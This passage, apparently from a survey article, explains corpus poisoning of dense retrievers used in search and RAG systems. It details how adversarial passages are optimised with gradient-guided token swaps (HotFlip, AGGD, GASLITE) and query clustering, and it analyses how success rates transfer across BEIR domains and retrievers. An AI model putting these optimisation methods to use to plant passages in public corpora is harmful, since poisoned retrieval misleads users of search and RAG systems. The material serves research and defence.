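# Transfer of adversarial passages between domains in dense retrieval

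## Dense retrieval and the poisoning of its corpus

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning. A dense retriever is a model that turns queries and passages into vectors, called embeddings, and returns the passages whose vectors score highest against the query's. Semantic search engines use dense retrievers, as do retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model answers using the retrieved passages.

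An adversarial passage is a text optimised so that a dense retriever returns it for queries to which it is not relevant. The passage is optimised on one set of queries, the source domain, but it can also be retrieved for queries from other domains. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that 50 passages optimised on questions about Wikipedia articles also came up for 94% of the questions put to a collection of financial posts. How far that result holds, and for which retrievers, depends partly on how a retriever computes its scores and partly on what "transfer" means.

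### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Older search methods match words. BM25, the one usually used as a baseline, scores a passage by the query terms it contains, so it can miss a passage that answers the question in other words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the passage with the answer has the word "villain" instead.

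Their Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses two neural networks, both built on the pretrained language model BERT. One maps a question $q$ to a vector $E_Q(q)$ of 768 numbers, the other maps a passage $p$ to a vector $E_P(p)$ of the same dimension, and the score of the pair is the inner product of the two:

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

Because this formula doesn't require the question and the passage to go through a network together, the operator can encode the whole collection in advance and keep the vectors in an index. In the DPR experiments, the collection was 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. When a question comes in, the system encodes only the question and looks up the $k$ passages with the highest scores, where $k$ is usually between 20 and 100. On questions from Google users, DPR placed a passage with the answer among the first 20 results 78.4% of the time,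 compared with 59.1% for BM25.

DPR learns its encoders from pairs of a question and a passage that answers it. For each question the training loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

which falls when the right passage $p^+$ scores high and the irrelevant passages $p_j^-$ score low. In the best DPR model the irrelevant passages are the right answers to other questions, plus one passage that BM25 ranks high but that lacks the answer. All of them are ordinary prose, so the loss never directly penalises a high score for a string of nonsense.

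Many retrievers use cosine similarity instead of the inner product. The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, while cosine similarity is the cosine alone. For the query vector (1, 0), the passage vector (1.5, 2) has a higher inner product than (0.9, 0.3), 1.5 compared with 0.9, even though it points well away from the query. Its cosine similarity is lower, 0.6 compared with 0.95. The two functions are equal when every vector has length 1.

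Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, trained two models that differed only in whether they scored passages by inner product or cosine similarity. The inner-product model retrieved longer documents, because longer documents tend to get longer vectors. The two models differed most on a collection of COVID-19 papers in which about 42,000 of 171,000 entries are only a title. The cosine model favoured these entries and scored 15.3 points lower on ranking quality. An attacker who lengthens a passage's vector can raise its inner product with a query, but not its cosine similarity.

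The attacks of 2023 mostly targeted three older retrievers: DPR, ANCE and Contriever. DPR has one version trained on Natural Questions alone (DPR-nq) and another trained on several question-answering sets (DPR-mul). ANCE was trained on web search queries, with difficult irrelevant passages repeatedly drawn from an index of the collection. Contriever, from *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), was trained without labelled pairs, and a second version, Contriever-ms, was then fine-tuned on the web search set MS MARCO. Newer retrievers are built on large language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose ones (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) and three tuned for reasoning (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed). Each has 4 to 8 billion parameters, compared with Contriever's 110 million.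 They also tested BGE-M3, a mid-sized model of the older architecture. All the dense retrievers in that comparison except Contriever score by cosine. Li and colleagues use "Contriever" to mean the fine-tuned version, so their results for it should be compared with the 2023 results for Contriever-ms.

### Corpus poisoning

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the collection that a retriever searches, without changing the retrieval model. Zhong and colleagues distinguish this from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. Deleting an adversarial passage and its vector from the index restores the earlier search results exactly, whereas the effects of data poisoning remain in the trained model's weights. The terminology is not quite settled, though. A 2020 paper by Schuster and colleagues has "corpus poisoning" in its title, but Zhong and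 colleagues class it as data poisoning. More recent work on RAG has also widened the term. *ProGRank* (2026) applies it to attacks that inject or modify passages so that chosen queries retrieve them and the language model's answer changes as a result. Here the term has the narrower sense, in which the attack has succeeded once the passage is among the results.

Such an attack requires a way to add text to the collection. Zhong and colleagues name Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can write, and expect that the technique could be used to manipulate search engines. A search engine that crawls the web also takes in whatever site owners publish. Some standard research collections consist of this kind of text. MS MARCO holds passages from various web sources, and the financial collection mentioned above consists of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. A company's internal archive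 is a harder target. *VerTox* (2026), which describes an attack on neural ranking models, has a threat model that mainly covers open settings such as web and vertical search and excludes collections behind a firewall.

In the experiments, researchers insert the passages directly into the corpus, without having to get past a moderator, and measure what happens afterwards. A success rate therefore applies only if the passages have been accepted and not removed.

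### What the attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of test queries with at least one adversarial passage in the top $k$ results, where $k$ is 20 unless stated. For a set of test queries $Q$ and a set of adversarial passages $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\,\bigl|\{\,q \in Q : \text{top}_k(q) \cap \mathcal{A} \neq \emptyset\,\}\bigr|$$

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a collection and we run five queries. For query 1, the correct passage is at rank 1 and an adversarial passage is at rank 20. For query 2, an adversarial passage is at rank 1 and the correct one is at rank 2. For query 3, all 20 retrieved passages are adversarial. Queries 4 and 5 each return a correct passage and no adversarial ones. Three of the five queries return at least one adversarial passage, so the attack success rate is 60%.

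Query 1 counts as much as query 3, although a person searching would probably not notice anything wrong with its results. The formula depends only on whether an adversarial passage is present, not on its rank or on how many good passages remain. There is a case for counting this way, since a RAG system may pass all 20 results to the language model, and a single passage of misinformation might then be enough to produce a wrong answer. But an attack success rate of 94% does not mean that search has failed for 94% of queries. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) separately reports how often the retriever returns at least one correct document. In the example, that figure is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and queries 1 and 2 count towards both rates.

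The smallest measurable change in the rate depends on the number of test queries. One set used for transfer tests has 50 queries, so a single query moves the rate by two percentage points, compared with 0.01 points in another set that has 10,000.

### Three meanings of transfer

"Transfer" can refer to new queries, to a new domain or to a new model, and results on one say little about the others.

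Researchers routinely test attacks on held-out queries from the source domain, because an attack that works only on the queries used to build it would be of little interest. Zhong and colleagues optimise on the training questions of a dataset and report success on its test questions. *TROPT* (2026) is a narrower example, in which all the queries concern Harry Potter. It used 61 queries for optimisation and 62 for testing, and ten passages in a collection of about 8 million reached success rates of 72% to 76% on two models. *TROPT* describes this experiment under the heading "Cross-Domain Generalization", but the test queries share both topic and collection with the source queries, so the experiment measures transfer to new queries within the same domain.

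Cross-domain transfer here means that adversarial passages succeed in a target domain different from the source domain, with the same retrieval model. The target domain has different queries and different genuine passages competing with the adversarial ones. A single adversarial passage reaches the top 20 exactly when its score beats that of the 20th-best genuine passage for the query. Adding genuine passages to a collection can raise that 20th-best score but cannot lower it. Other things equal, a small collection is therefore easier to poison than a large one, and a difference in success between two domains may reflect the sizes of the collections as well as their subjects.

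Cross-model transfer, meaning success against a retrieval model other than the one used to optimise the passage, has been rare. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates under 0.5% even between Contriever and its fine-tuned version, and in 2026 Li and colleagues found rates below 1% for every pairing among eight retrievers. A passage optimised on encyclopedia questions may therefore work on finance questions but fail if the operator switches to another model.

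### The BEIR test sets

Nearly all the cross-domain results come from BEIR, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues built to test how well retrievers handle material they were not trained on. It collects 18 English datasets covering nine tasks. MS MARCO, on which most of the tested models had trained, served as the in-domain comparison. Averaged over the 18 datasets, the dense retrievers ANCE and DPR ranked results 7.4% and 47.7% worse than BM25, respectively. The 2023 finding that adversarial passages still work outside their source domain surprised its discoverers partly because dense retrievers themselves had done so poorly there.

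Eleven test sets matter for what follows. The table gives their contents and sizes as Thakur and colleagues report them.

| Test set | Query | What the retriever should find | Test queries | Size of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | A question typed into Google | The Wikipedia passage with the answer | 3,452 | 2,681,468 |
| MS MARCO | A query from Bing's search logs | A relevant passage from the web | 6,980 | 8,841,823 |
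| HotpotQA | A question that needs facts from several paragraphs | The Wikipedia passages that together answer it | 7,405 | 5,233,329 |
| FiQA | A question on personal finance or investment | A StackExchange post that answers it | 648 | 57,638 |
| Quora | A question from the site Quora | Another question with the same meaning | 10,000 | 522,931 |
| FEVER | A factual claim | Wikipedia text that bears on the claim | 6,666 | 5,416,568 |
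| TREC-COVID | A question about the COVID-19 pandemic | Scientific articles on the point | 50 | 171,332 |
| ArguAna | A whole argument from a debate website | The best counterargument | 1,406 | 8,674 |
| SCIDOCS | The title of a scientific paper | Papers that it cites | 1,000 | 25,657 |
| SciFact | A scientific claim | Abstracts with evidence on the claim | 300 | 5,183 |
| NFCorpus | A title or phrase from a nutrition website | Medical articles from PubMed | 323 | 3,633 |

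The largest collection is more than two thousand times the size of the smallest, so a fixed number of adversarial passages makes up a very different share of each. Fifty passages are about 0.002% of the NQ collection, 0.6% of ArguAna and 1.4% of NFCorpus.

"Domain" in this benchmark mixes subject matter with task. NQ, HotpotQA and FEVER all search Wikipedia. Moving an attack from NQ to HotpotQA changes little about the text or the questions, while moving it to FEVER replaces the questions with claims. Zhong and colleagues count both HotpotQA and FEVER among their seven unseen domains. FiQA changes the subject and the style of writing, but its queries are still questions. ArguAna's debates cover all sorts of topics, so it differs from NQ mainly in the form of the query, which averages 193 words compared with NQ's nine, and in what counts as a correct result, which is a text that disagrees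 with the query. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023), a follow-up to the benchmark, describes argument retrieval and fact checking as related to ordinary search but distinct from it.

Thakur and colleagues measured how similar the datasets are by comparing how often each word occurs in them. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the relative frequencies of word $k$ in two datasets, the overlap is $\sum_k \min(S_k,T_k) / \sum_k \max(S_k,T_k)$, which is 1 for identical word frequencies and 0 for no shared words. Overlap between different domains was rather low. But this measures only vocabulary, and two datasets could share most of their words while requiring opposite things of a retriever. Li and colleagues instead label each dataset by task and by the source of its texts, and each query by type. Their scheme groups FiQA and Quora together as online communities and places ArguAna among specialised knowledge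 bases. Under this scheme, a low success rate on ArguAna could come from the unusual task, the long queries or the source of the texts, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which.

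## How one passage is made to match many queries

An adversarial passage has a single vector, which has to score well against thousands of different queries. Zhong and colleagues handle this by averaging. They take a sample of queries $Q$ from the source domain and look for the passage $a$ whose inner product with them is highest on average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a)$$

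The passage's vector is the same in every term of the sum, so we can move it outside:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a) = \bar{q}^\top E_P(a), \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q)$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the mean of the query vectors, so matching thousands of queries on average is the same problem as matching the single vector $\bar{q}$. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) uses this second form, which also works for cosine similarity if every vector has length 1.

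Suppose three queries have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and a passage has the vector (0.9, 0.5). The passage's inner products with the queries are 0.9, 1.02 and 0.94, which average about 0.953. The mean of the query vectors is (0.8, 0.467), and its inner product with the passage is also about 0.953 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.467 × 0.5).

The second form is much faster to compute. The 2023 code processes each query-passage pair separately, and Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, found that it took about four hours on one GPU to produce one passage. When they replaced each batch of queries with its precomputed mean, the time fell to 15 minutes. With ten passages and held-out NQ queries, the success rate stayed about the same on Contriever (97.2% before, 96.9% after) and rose from 14.3% to 22.2% on ANCE. The two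 forms are equal for the same batch, so the formula can't explain the rise on ANCE, which more likely comes from some other difference between the two programs.

### What the objective leaves out

This objective depends on the sample queries, the two encoders and the passage, but not on the texts in the target collection. An attacker can therefore add a finished passage to any collection that the same retriever searches, without optimising it again. To be returned for a query, the passage must still outscore the 20th-best genuine passage, whose score depends on the collection.

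The table adds a second passage to the example.

| | Query (1, 0) | Query (0.8, 0.6) | Query (0.6, 0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage at (0.9, 0.5) | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.953 |
| Passage at (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.853 |

Suppose that in one collection the 20th-best genuine passage scores 0.85 for every query. The passage at (0.9, 0.5) then reaches the top 20 for all three queries. In a collection with better matches, where the 20th-best genuine passage scores 0.95, it reaches the top 20 only for the second query, while the passage at (0.6, 0.8) would reach it for two queries despite its lower average.

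The average is a stand-in for the attacker's goal, which is to beat the threshold for as many queries as possible. Ben-Tov and Sharif start from that goal but drop the threshold for two reasons. Their attacker can't read the collection, which may also change, and a search that uses gradients needs a smooth quantity to increase, which a count of successes is not. In their tests with a single passage, success on held-out queries rose with the average as the search went on. Those tests used only one collection, so they don't show that a higher average helps equally in every collection.

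### How gradients guide the search

A passage is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about $10^{135}$ sequences of 30 tokens, far too many to try. The attacker also can't simply compute an ideal vector and convert it into words, because there may be no text with that vector.

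Zhong and colleagues use HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers. It starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time, using gradients to guess which replacements will help. The encoder begins by giving each token a vector of its own. The gradient $g_i$ describes how the average score responds to small changes in the vector of the token at position $i$. If $e_t$ is the vector of the current token and $e_{t'}$ that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the score is

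$$\Delta \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)^\top g_i$$

For example, suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token's vector is (0.2, 0.1). Replacing that token with one at (0.5, 0.1) should raise the score by 0.6, while one at (0.3, 0.6) should lower the score by 0.3.

One matrix multiplication gives the estimate for the whole vocabulary, whereas an exact answer would require running the encoder once for every token. The method needs white-box access, meaning access to the retriever's weights and gradients. Anyone can get this access for the retrievers in these experiments, since their weights are public.

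The estimate is rough because it treats the encoder as linear, and replacing a whole token is not a small change. Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of replacements with the replacements' true effects. The best replacement ranked first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. HotFlip therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. At each step of the 2023 attack, the program picks a random position, shortlists 100 tokens for it, runs the encoder on each resulting passage and keeps the best one.

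To measure how much the gradient contributes, Su and colleagues ran the same search with random shortlists. In one comparison, the random version needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30. But with equal shortlists of 150 and a single adversarial passage, random replacement succeeded on 80% of NQ test queries against Contriever, compared with 91% for HotFlip. Contriever seems to be so easy to attack that even a crude search works, whereas against ANCE random replacement succeeded on only 31% of queries, compared with 66% for HotFlip.

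Zhong and colleagues made all their passages 50 tokens long, except in some tests of passage length, and ran 5,000 replacement steps. Each position is therefore chosen about 100 times, and the program scores around 500,000 candidate passages, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Each step also uses only 64 queries, so a replacement that helps with one batch may not help with the next. The search finds a good passage, but there is no reason to think it is the best one.

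When Li and colleagues continued the search against Contriever-ms for up to 20,000 steps in their 2025 reproduction, success generally kept rising, most of all with a single passage. Extra length made less difference. With 50 passages against the same retriever, Zhong and colleagues measured 63.5% success on NQ for passages of 10 tokens, 81.6% for 20 and 79.2% for 100. Starting from placeholder tokens instead of a real passage also made little difference, lowering their success with ten passages against Contriever from 98.1% to 95.8%.

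### One passage for each group of similar queries

A single vector can't be close to queries that point in very different directions. If the passage vector has length 1, its highest possible average inner product with the queries is the length of their mean vector, which gets shorter as the queries spread out. For the three queries in the example, this maximum is 0.926. Adding a fourth query at (−1, 0) lowers it to 0.495. A longer passage vector would raise the average, but it can't change which queries have a negative inner product with the passage.

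Zhong and colleagues therefore divide the training queries into groups by k-means clustering and optimise one passage for each group. K-means assigns each query vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its queries, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With two clusters, the fourth query in the example would have its own passage, and the other three would share one. The maximum averages would then be 1 and 0.926. Each passage has to match the mean vector of its cluster, which is the centre that k-means finds.

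The 2023 experiments used between 1 and 500 passages. NQ has 132,803 training queries, so with 50 clusters each passage has to match about 2,700 of them on average. Adding passages greatly raised the success rate against the retrievers that were harder to attack. On held-out NQ queries, the success rate against DPR-nq was 0% with one passage, 3.8% with ten and 18.8% with 50. With 500, it was at least 50% against all five main retrievers. Zhong and colleagues still used 50 in most experiments, including the cross-domain ones, because their computing resources were limited. At four hours per passage, 500 passages would take 2,000 hours on one GPU.

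K-means is not necessarily the best way to divide the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best set of vectors for a fixed number of passages is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They compared k-means with other clustering methods and with a greedy method that repeatedly picks the candidate vector that reaches the most remaining queries. K-means did best overall. The greedy method was slightly better for some retrievers with fewer than 100 passages, but unlike k-means, it requires access to the collection.

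### AGGD: searching every position

HotFlip wastes some computation because it picks positions at random. If none of the shortlisted tokens improves the passage at one position, the program may pick that position again and recheck the same tokens. In a two-token passage, the chance of this on the next step is one half.

Su and colleagues propose approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD), which searches all positions at every step. For a passage of 30 tokens and a shortlist of 150, HotFlip takes the 150 most promising tokens for one random position, while AGGD takes the five most promising for each of the 30 positions. AGGD then scores the 150 resulting passages and keeps the best. If none is an improvement, it tries the next five tokens for each position instead of repeating the same ones. Both methods score the same number of passages per step, but AGGD's shortlist is better. Using Contriever,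 Su and colleagues drew up shortlists for the same passages by AGGD, HotFlip and random choice. The best candidate overall was in AGGD's list more than 85% of the time and in HotFlip's less than 13%.

Better shortlists did not always produce much better attacks. With a single passage against ANCE, AGGD raised the success rate over HotFlip's from 65.7% to 80.9% on NQ and from 76.2% to 93.6% on MS MARCO. On the other four retrievers it gained at most five percentage points, and it did slightly worse than HotFlip against DPR-nq on MS MARCO. These smaller differences are within one standard deviation of AGGD's four runs. AGGD's advantage was also most consistent on ANCE in other domains.

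These rates cannot be compared with those from 2023, because Su and colleagues cut each large test collection to 10,000 randomly chosen passages. Their HotFlip passage succeeded on 65.7% of NQ queries against ANCE, compared with 1.0% for a single passage in Zhong and colleagues' tests on the full collection of 2.7 million. The smaller collection probably accounts for most of the difference; a stronger search is unlikely to be the reason, because Su and colleagues used shorter passages and fewer steps.

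### GASLITE: a better estimate and usable text

GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif presented at the security conference CCS in 2025, also builds on HotFlip. To get a more reliable estimate, it averages the gradients at 50 random variants of the passage, each with one token changed. It then uses that estimate to revise 20 positions one after another, without recalculating the gradient for each replacement. The target throughout is the mean query vector.

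GASLITE also discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. An attacker posts text on a website, and the retriever's tokenizer may split it into different tokens from those the search selected. For example, the tokens "pass" and "age" might become the single token "passage". The passage would then have a different vector and might lose its high score.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested these changes with a single passage about Harry Potter against E5, a retriever that scores by cosine similarity. The full method put the passage in the top ten for 84.6% of the queries used in the optimisation. Success fell to 80.7% when they changed only one position per step, to 74.4% without the check on tokens, and to 71.2% without the averaged gradients. It fell to 7.2% when they dropped the averaged gradients and scored each query separately instead of using the mean vector. The two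 forms of the objective have the same maximum, so this last result reflects a difference in speed, and Ben-Tov and Sharif note that their code favours the mean-vector form.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran GASLITE and the 2023 attack on general MS MARCO queries, with 100 passages each. Against Contriever, GASLITE reached the top ten for 93.6% of held-out queries and the 2023 method for 4.4%, far below the 98.6% that Zhong and colleagues reported for Contriever on MS MARCO with only 50 passages. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, Ben-Tov and Sharif counted the top ten rather than the top 20, began every passage with a fixed message, and converted the tokens to text before testing. They don't say how much each difference contributed, but in their tests on single queries they name the conversion as the main reason for the 2023 method's poor results. The rates reported in 2023 assume an attacker who controls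 the retriever's input tokens, not one who can only post text.

To estimate how much a better search could achieve, Ben-Tov and Sharif skipped the text and inserted vectors that match the cluster means exactly. With 100 such vectors, success against E5 on MS MARCO was 47.1%, compared with 9.5% for actual GASLITE passages, so a better search could help a great deal. Against MiniLM, another cosine retriever, the ideal vectors reached only 1.3% of queries and the GASLITE passages 0.9%. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that fully maximising the objective guarantees a place in the top results, but the MiniLM result shows that this is too strong, since a vector can match the mean of a varied group of queries exactly and still rank below genuine passages for nearly all of them.

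### What the passages look like

The basic objective does not reward grammar or sense, so most of the resulting text is unreadable. Zhong and colleagues print several passages optimised against Contriever, with some of the NQ queries in each cluster. The passage for a cluster of basketball questions includes "rookie", "russell", "bulls" and "baskets", along with unrelated words such as "cinematography" and "parades". A passage for questions about biology and medicine includes "cell", "nervous" and "growing", but also "presbyterian".

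Some clusters group questions more by form than by subject. One contains questions about the number of lakes in New York State, the number of judges on a supreme court and the strength of an earthquake in Japan. Its passage contains "observation numbers" and "waterfront", but also "microwave" and "refrigerator". Another cluster contains questions about who played various film roles, and its passage includes "actor", "actress" and, twice in a row, "whose".

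GASLITE's passages also contain recognisable topic words. One of the shortest, written for questions about Harry Potter, includes "wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy". The longer passages read as a jumble, but Ben-Tov and Sharif consider their texts arguably more natural than those of the 2023 method, partly because their search starts from fluent text and uses only printable tokens.

The odd words that mean nothing to a reader must contribute a great deal to a passage's score, because the topic words alone don't explain it. For comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif filled passages with the sample queries themselves, which supply plenty of relevant words. On general MS MARCO queries, 100 of these passages reached Contriever's top ten for only 0.4% of held-out queries, compared with 93.6% for GASLITE.

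## Attack success measured in other domains

To test an adversarial passage in another domain, researchers add it unchanged to the new collection, run that collection's test queries and count how many return it. The most detailed tests come from Zhong and colleagues (2023), who used 50 passages and one retriever, and Su and colleagues (2024), who mostly used a single passage but tested five retrievers.

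### Fifty passages against Contriever

Using Contriever as the retriever, Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages on the training queries of NQ and another 50 on those of MS MARCO. They then inserted each set unchanged into the full collections of other BEIR test sets. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages, with the largest collections first. The figures in brackets are for held-out queries from the source domain.

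| Target domain | Size of collection | Passages from NQ | Passages from MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 95.3 | (98.6) |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 97.9 | 86.4 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NQ | 2.7 million | (99.4) | 98.7 |
| Quora | 523,000 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| FiQA | 58,000 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| SCIDOCS | 26,000 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
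| ArguAna | 8,700 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

The attack success rate on HotpotQA rounds to 100.0%, which means at most three failures in 7,405 test queries. But HotpotQA and FEVER use Wikipedia as their corpus, as NQ does, so they are the easiest tests of transfer from NQ. Passages optimised on NQ have an average success rate of 89.3% over the seven unseen domains, or 85.4% without those two. On FiQA, a harder test, 610 of the 648 queries returned a passage optimised on NQ, and 627 returned one optimised on MS MARCO.

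TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, so 90% is 45 queries and the ten-point gap between the two sources is five queries. If we treat the queries as a random sample of those people might ask, the 95% confidence interval for 45 out of 50 is about 79% to 96%. For FiQA's 94.1%, the interval is 92% to 96%, and for Quora, which has 10,000 queries, the margin is about ±0.3 points.

These intervals don't account for randomness in the attack itself. Zhong and colleagues give one figure for each pair of domains, with no measure of variation between runs. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues ran their faster version of the attack with five random seeds. On held-out NQ queries against Contriever, the success rate averaged 73.1% with one passage (standard deviation 19.9 points) and 99.4% with 50 passages (standard deviation 0.2 points). The cross-domain rates for 50 passages are therefore probably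 fairly stable too, although Li and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the experiment.

A more serious limitation is that Zhong and colleagues ran the cross-domain test only on Contriever, which was by far the easiest of the five main retrievers to attack. Their 94% result for financial questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for other retrievers.

### One passage against five retrievers

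Su and colleagues filled much of that gap. For each of five retrievers, they used AGGD to optimise a single 30-token passage on the training queries of NQ or MS MARCO. They then inserted it into the FiQA, NFCorpus, Quora, SCIDOCS and SciFact collections, after cutting the larger ones to 10,000 randomly chosen passages. The table gives the average success rate over four runs, as a percentage, with the standard deviation in brackets. The first two rows give the rates on held-out queries from the source domains.

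| Target | Source | Contriever | Contriever-ms | ANCE | DPR-mul | DPR-nq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | NQ | 92.5 (2.7) | 63.5 (8.7) | 80.9 (4.8) | 6.9 (1.7) | 2.2 (1.0) |
| MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 85.5 (3.8) | 24.4 (17.4) | 93.6 (1.0) | 12.8 (3.9) | 5.2 (1.0) |
| FiQA | NQ | 64.9 (15.9) | 4.9 (1.7) | 6.3 (1.9) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| FiQA | MS MARCO | 86.5 (1.9) | 15.7 (22.5) | 18.0 (1.4) | 3.6 (1.3) | 3.4 (1.8) |
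| NFCorpus | NQ | 46.8 (8.1) | 17.1 (4.3) | 37.7 (4.2) | 8.5 (1.3) | 12.2 (0.5) |
| NFCorpus | MS MARCO | 52.6 (13.9) | 18.7 (16.3) | 69.8 (3.6) | 26.2 (4.5) | 28.2 (4.0) |
| Quora | NQ | 73.9 (12.2) | 25.1 (7.0) | 77.7 (5.6) | 4.9 (1.1) | 6.4 (2.1) |
| Quora | MS MARCO | 86.9 (2.5) | 18.8 (21.5) | 91.1 (1.5) | 22.3 (4.2) | 26.0 (5.1) |
| SCIDOCS | NQ | 21.1 (7.8) | 12.0 (8.0) | 9.8 (2.0) | 0.9 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.1) |
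| SCIDOCS | MS MARCO | 23.2 (7.0) | 14.3 (20.7) | 31.9 (7.2) | 3.9 (1.6) | 1.1 (0.4) |
| SciFact | NQ | 22.9 (4.5) | 1.0 (0.6) | 6.8 (1.9) | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| SciFact | MS MARCO | 29.1 (10.4) | 2.7 (4.4) | 30.3 (6.5) | 2.4 (0.6) | 0.5 (0.3) |

The choice of retriever can matter more than the domain. On FiQA, a passage from MS MARCO succeeded on 86.5% of queries against Contriever and 3.4% against DPR-nq. Which domains are most vulnerable also depends on the retriever. With a passage from MS MARCO, Contriever is about equally vulnerable on Quora and FiQA, whereas the success rate against ANCE is 91.1% on Quora and 18.0% on FiQA. Su and colleagues don't explain this gap.

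The lowest rates amount to no transfer. An inserted passage that ranked at random among 10,000 genuine ones would reach the top 20 for 0.2% of queries, and the rates for both DPR models on FiQA, with passages from NQ, are no higher than that. In SciFact's smaller collection, chance would give 0.4%, and DPR-nq's 0.5% is hardly different. An ordinary passage from another subject would presumably do worse than chance, so this comparison slightly understates the attack's effect.

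Success in the source domain is a poor predictor of success in other domains. Against Contriever-ms, a passage from NQ succeeded on 63.5% of held-out NQ queries but only 4.9% of FiQA queries and 1.0% of SciFact queries. Against the DPR models, a passage from MS MARCO succeeded more often on Quora than on MS MARCO itself (26.0% versus 5.2% of queries for DPR-nq, and 22.3% versus 12.8% for DPR-mul). For both models, the attack also succeeded more often on NFCorpus than on MS MARCO.

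The MS MARCO rates in the second row are less precise than they look. Su and colleagues list 6,980 test queries for MS MARCO, but every rate they report for it in this experiment is a whole multiple of 1/172, which is what four runs with 43 queries would produce. DPR-nq's 5.2% would then be nine successes in 172 attempts. That sample is small, but not small enough to explain the difference from 26.0% on Quora. Passages from NQ, which has thousands of test queries, also show a rise for DPR-nq, though a smaller one, from 2.2% to 6.4%.

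Some of the standard deviations are very large. For Contriever-ms on FiQA, the average from MS MARCO is 15.7% and the standard deviation is 22.5. With four runs, this is possible only if one run reached about half the queries and the other three averaged 5% or less, so the average doesn't describe any of the four passages. An attacker who could test several passages on a sample of queries would keep the best one, so for some purposes the best run is more informative than the average.

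### Random replacement and larger numbers of passages

Su and colleagues ran the same cross-domain tests with passages built by random replacement, which uses no gradients. The table shows the average success rates with MS MARCO as the source.

| Target | Contriever | Contriever-ms | ANCE | DPR-mul | DPR-nq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 62.8 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| NFCorpus | 30.0 | 6.4 | 42.3 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
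| Quora | 62.6 | 3.8 | 74.1 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| SCIDOCS | 15.0 | 1.3 | 10.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| SciFact | 9.8 | <0.1 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Against Contriever on FiQA, random replacement with MS MARCO queries (62.8%) did almost as well as AGGD with NQ queries (64.9%), so changing the query source had about the same effect as using gradients. Against ANCE, random replacement reached 74.1% on Quora, four times AGGD's rate on FiQA, so the high rate on Quora evidently doesn't depend on a sophisticated search. Gradients make more difference on SciFact, where AGGD's rate is about three times that of random replacement against Contriever and four times against ANCE.

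In a second experiment, with two runs instead of four, Su and colleagues inserted ten passages instead of one. Success rates rose for nearly every combination, most of all where a single passage had done poorly. With AGGD passages from MS MARCO, success rose from 29.1% to 91.5% on SciFact against Contriever, and from 3.4% to 20.6% on FiQA against DPR-nq. A low rate with one passage therefore doesn't mean the rate will stay low if an attacker can add ten. HotFlip gained more from the extra passages than AGGD did. Against Contriever-ms on SCIDOCS, ten HotFlip passages from MS MARCO reached 68.1%, compared with 41.7% for AGGD.

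The source-domain rates for that experiment look odd, however. On held-out NQ queries against Contriever, Su and colleagues report 92.5% success with one AGGD passage and 91.6% with ten. Success against the other retrievers barely rises either, whereas in the 2023 experiment going from one passage to ten raised success on NQ from 84.2% to 98.1% against Contriever and from 1.0% to 14.7% against ANCE. It is hard to see why nine more passages would help so much in other domains and so little in the source domain. The ten-passage source-domain rates may contain an error, so they are not a safe baseline for judging how much less the attack succeeds in a new domain.

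### How the size of the collection affects the rates

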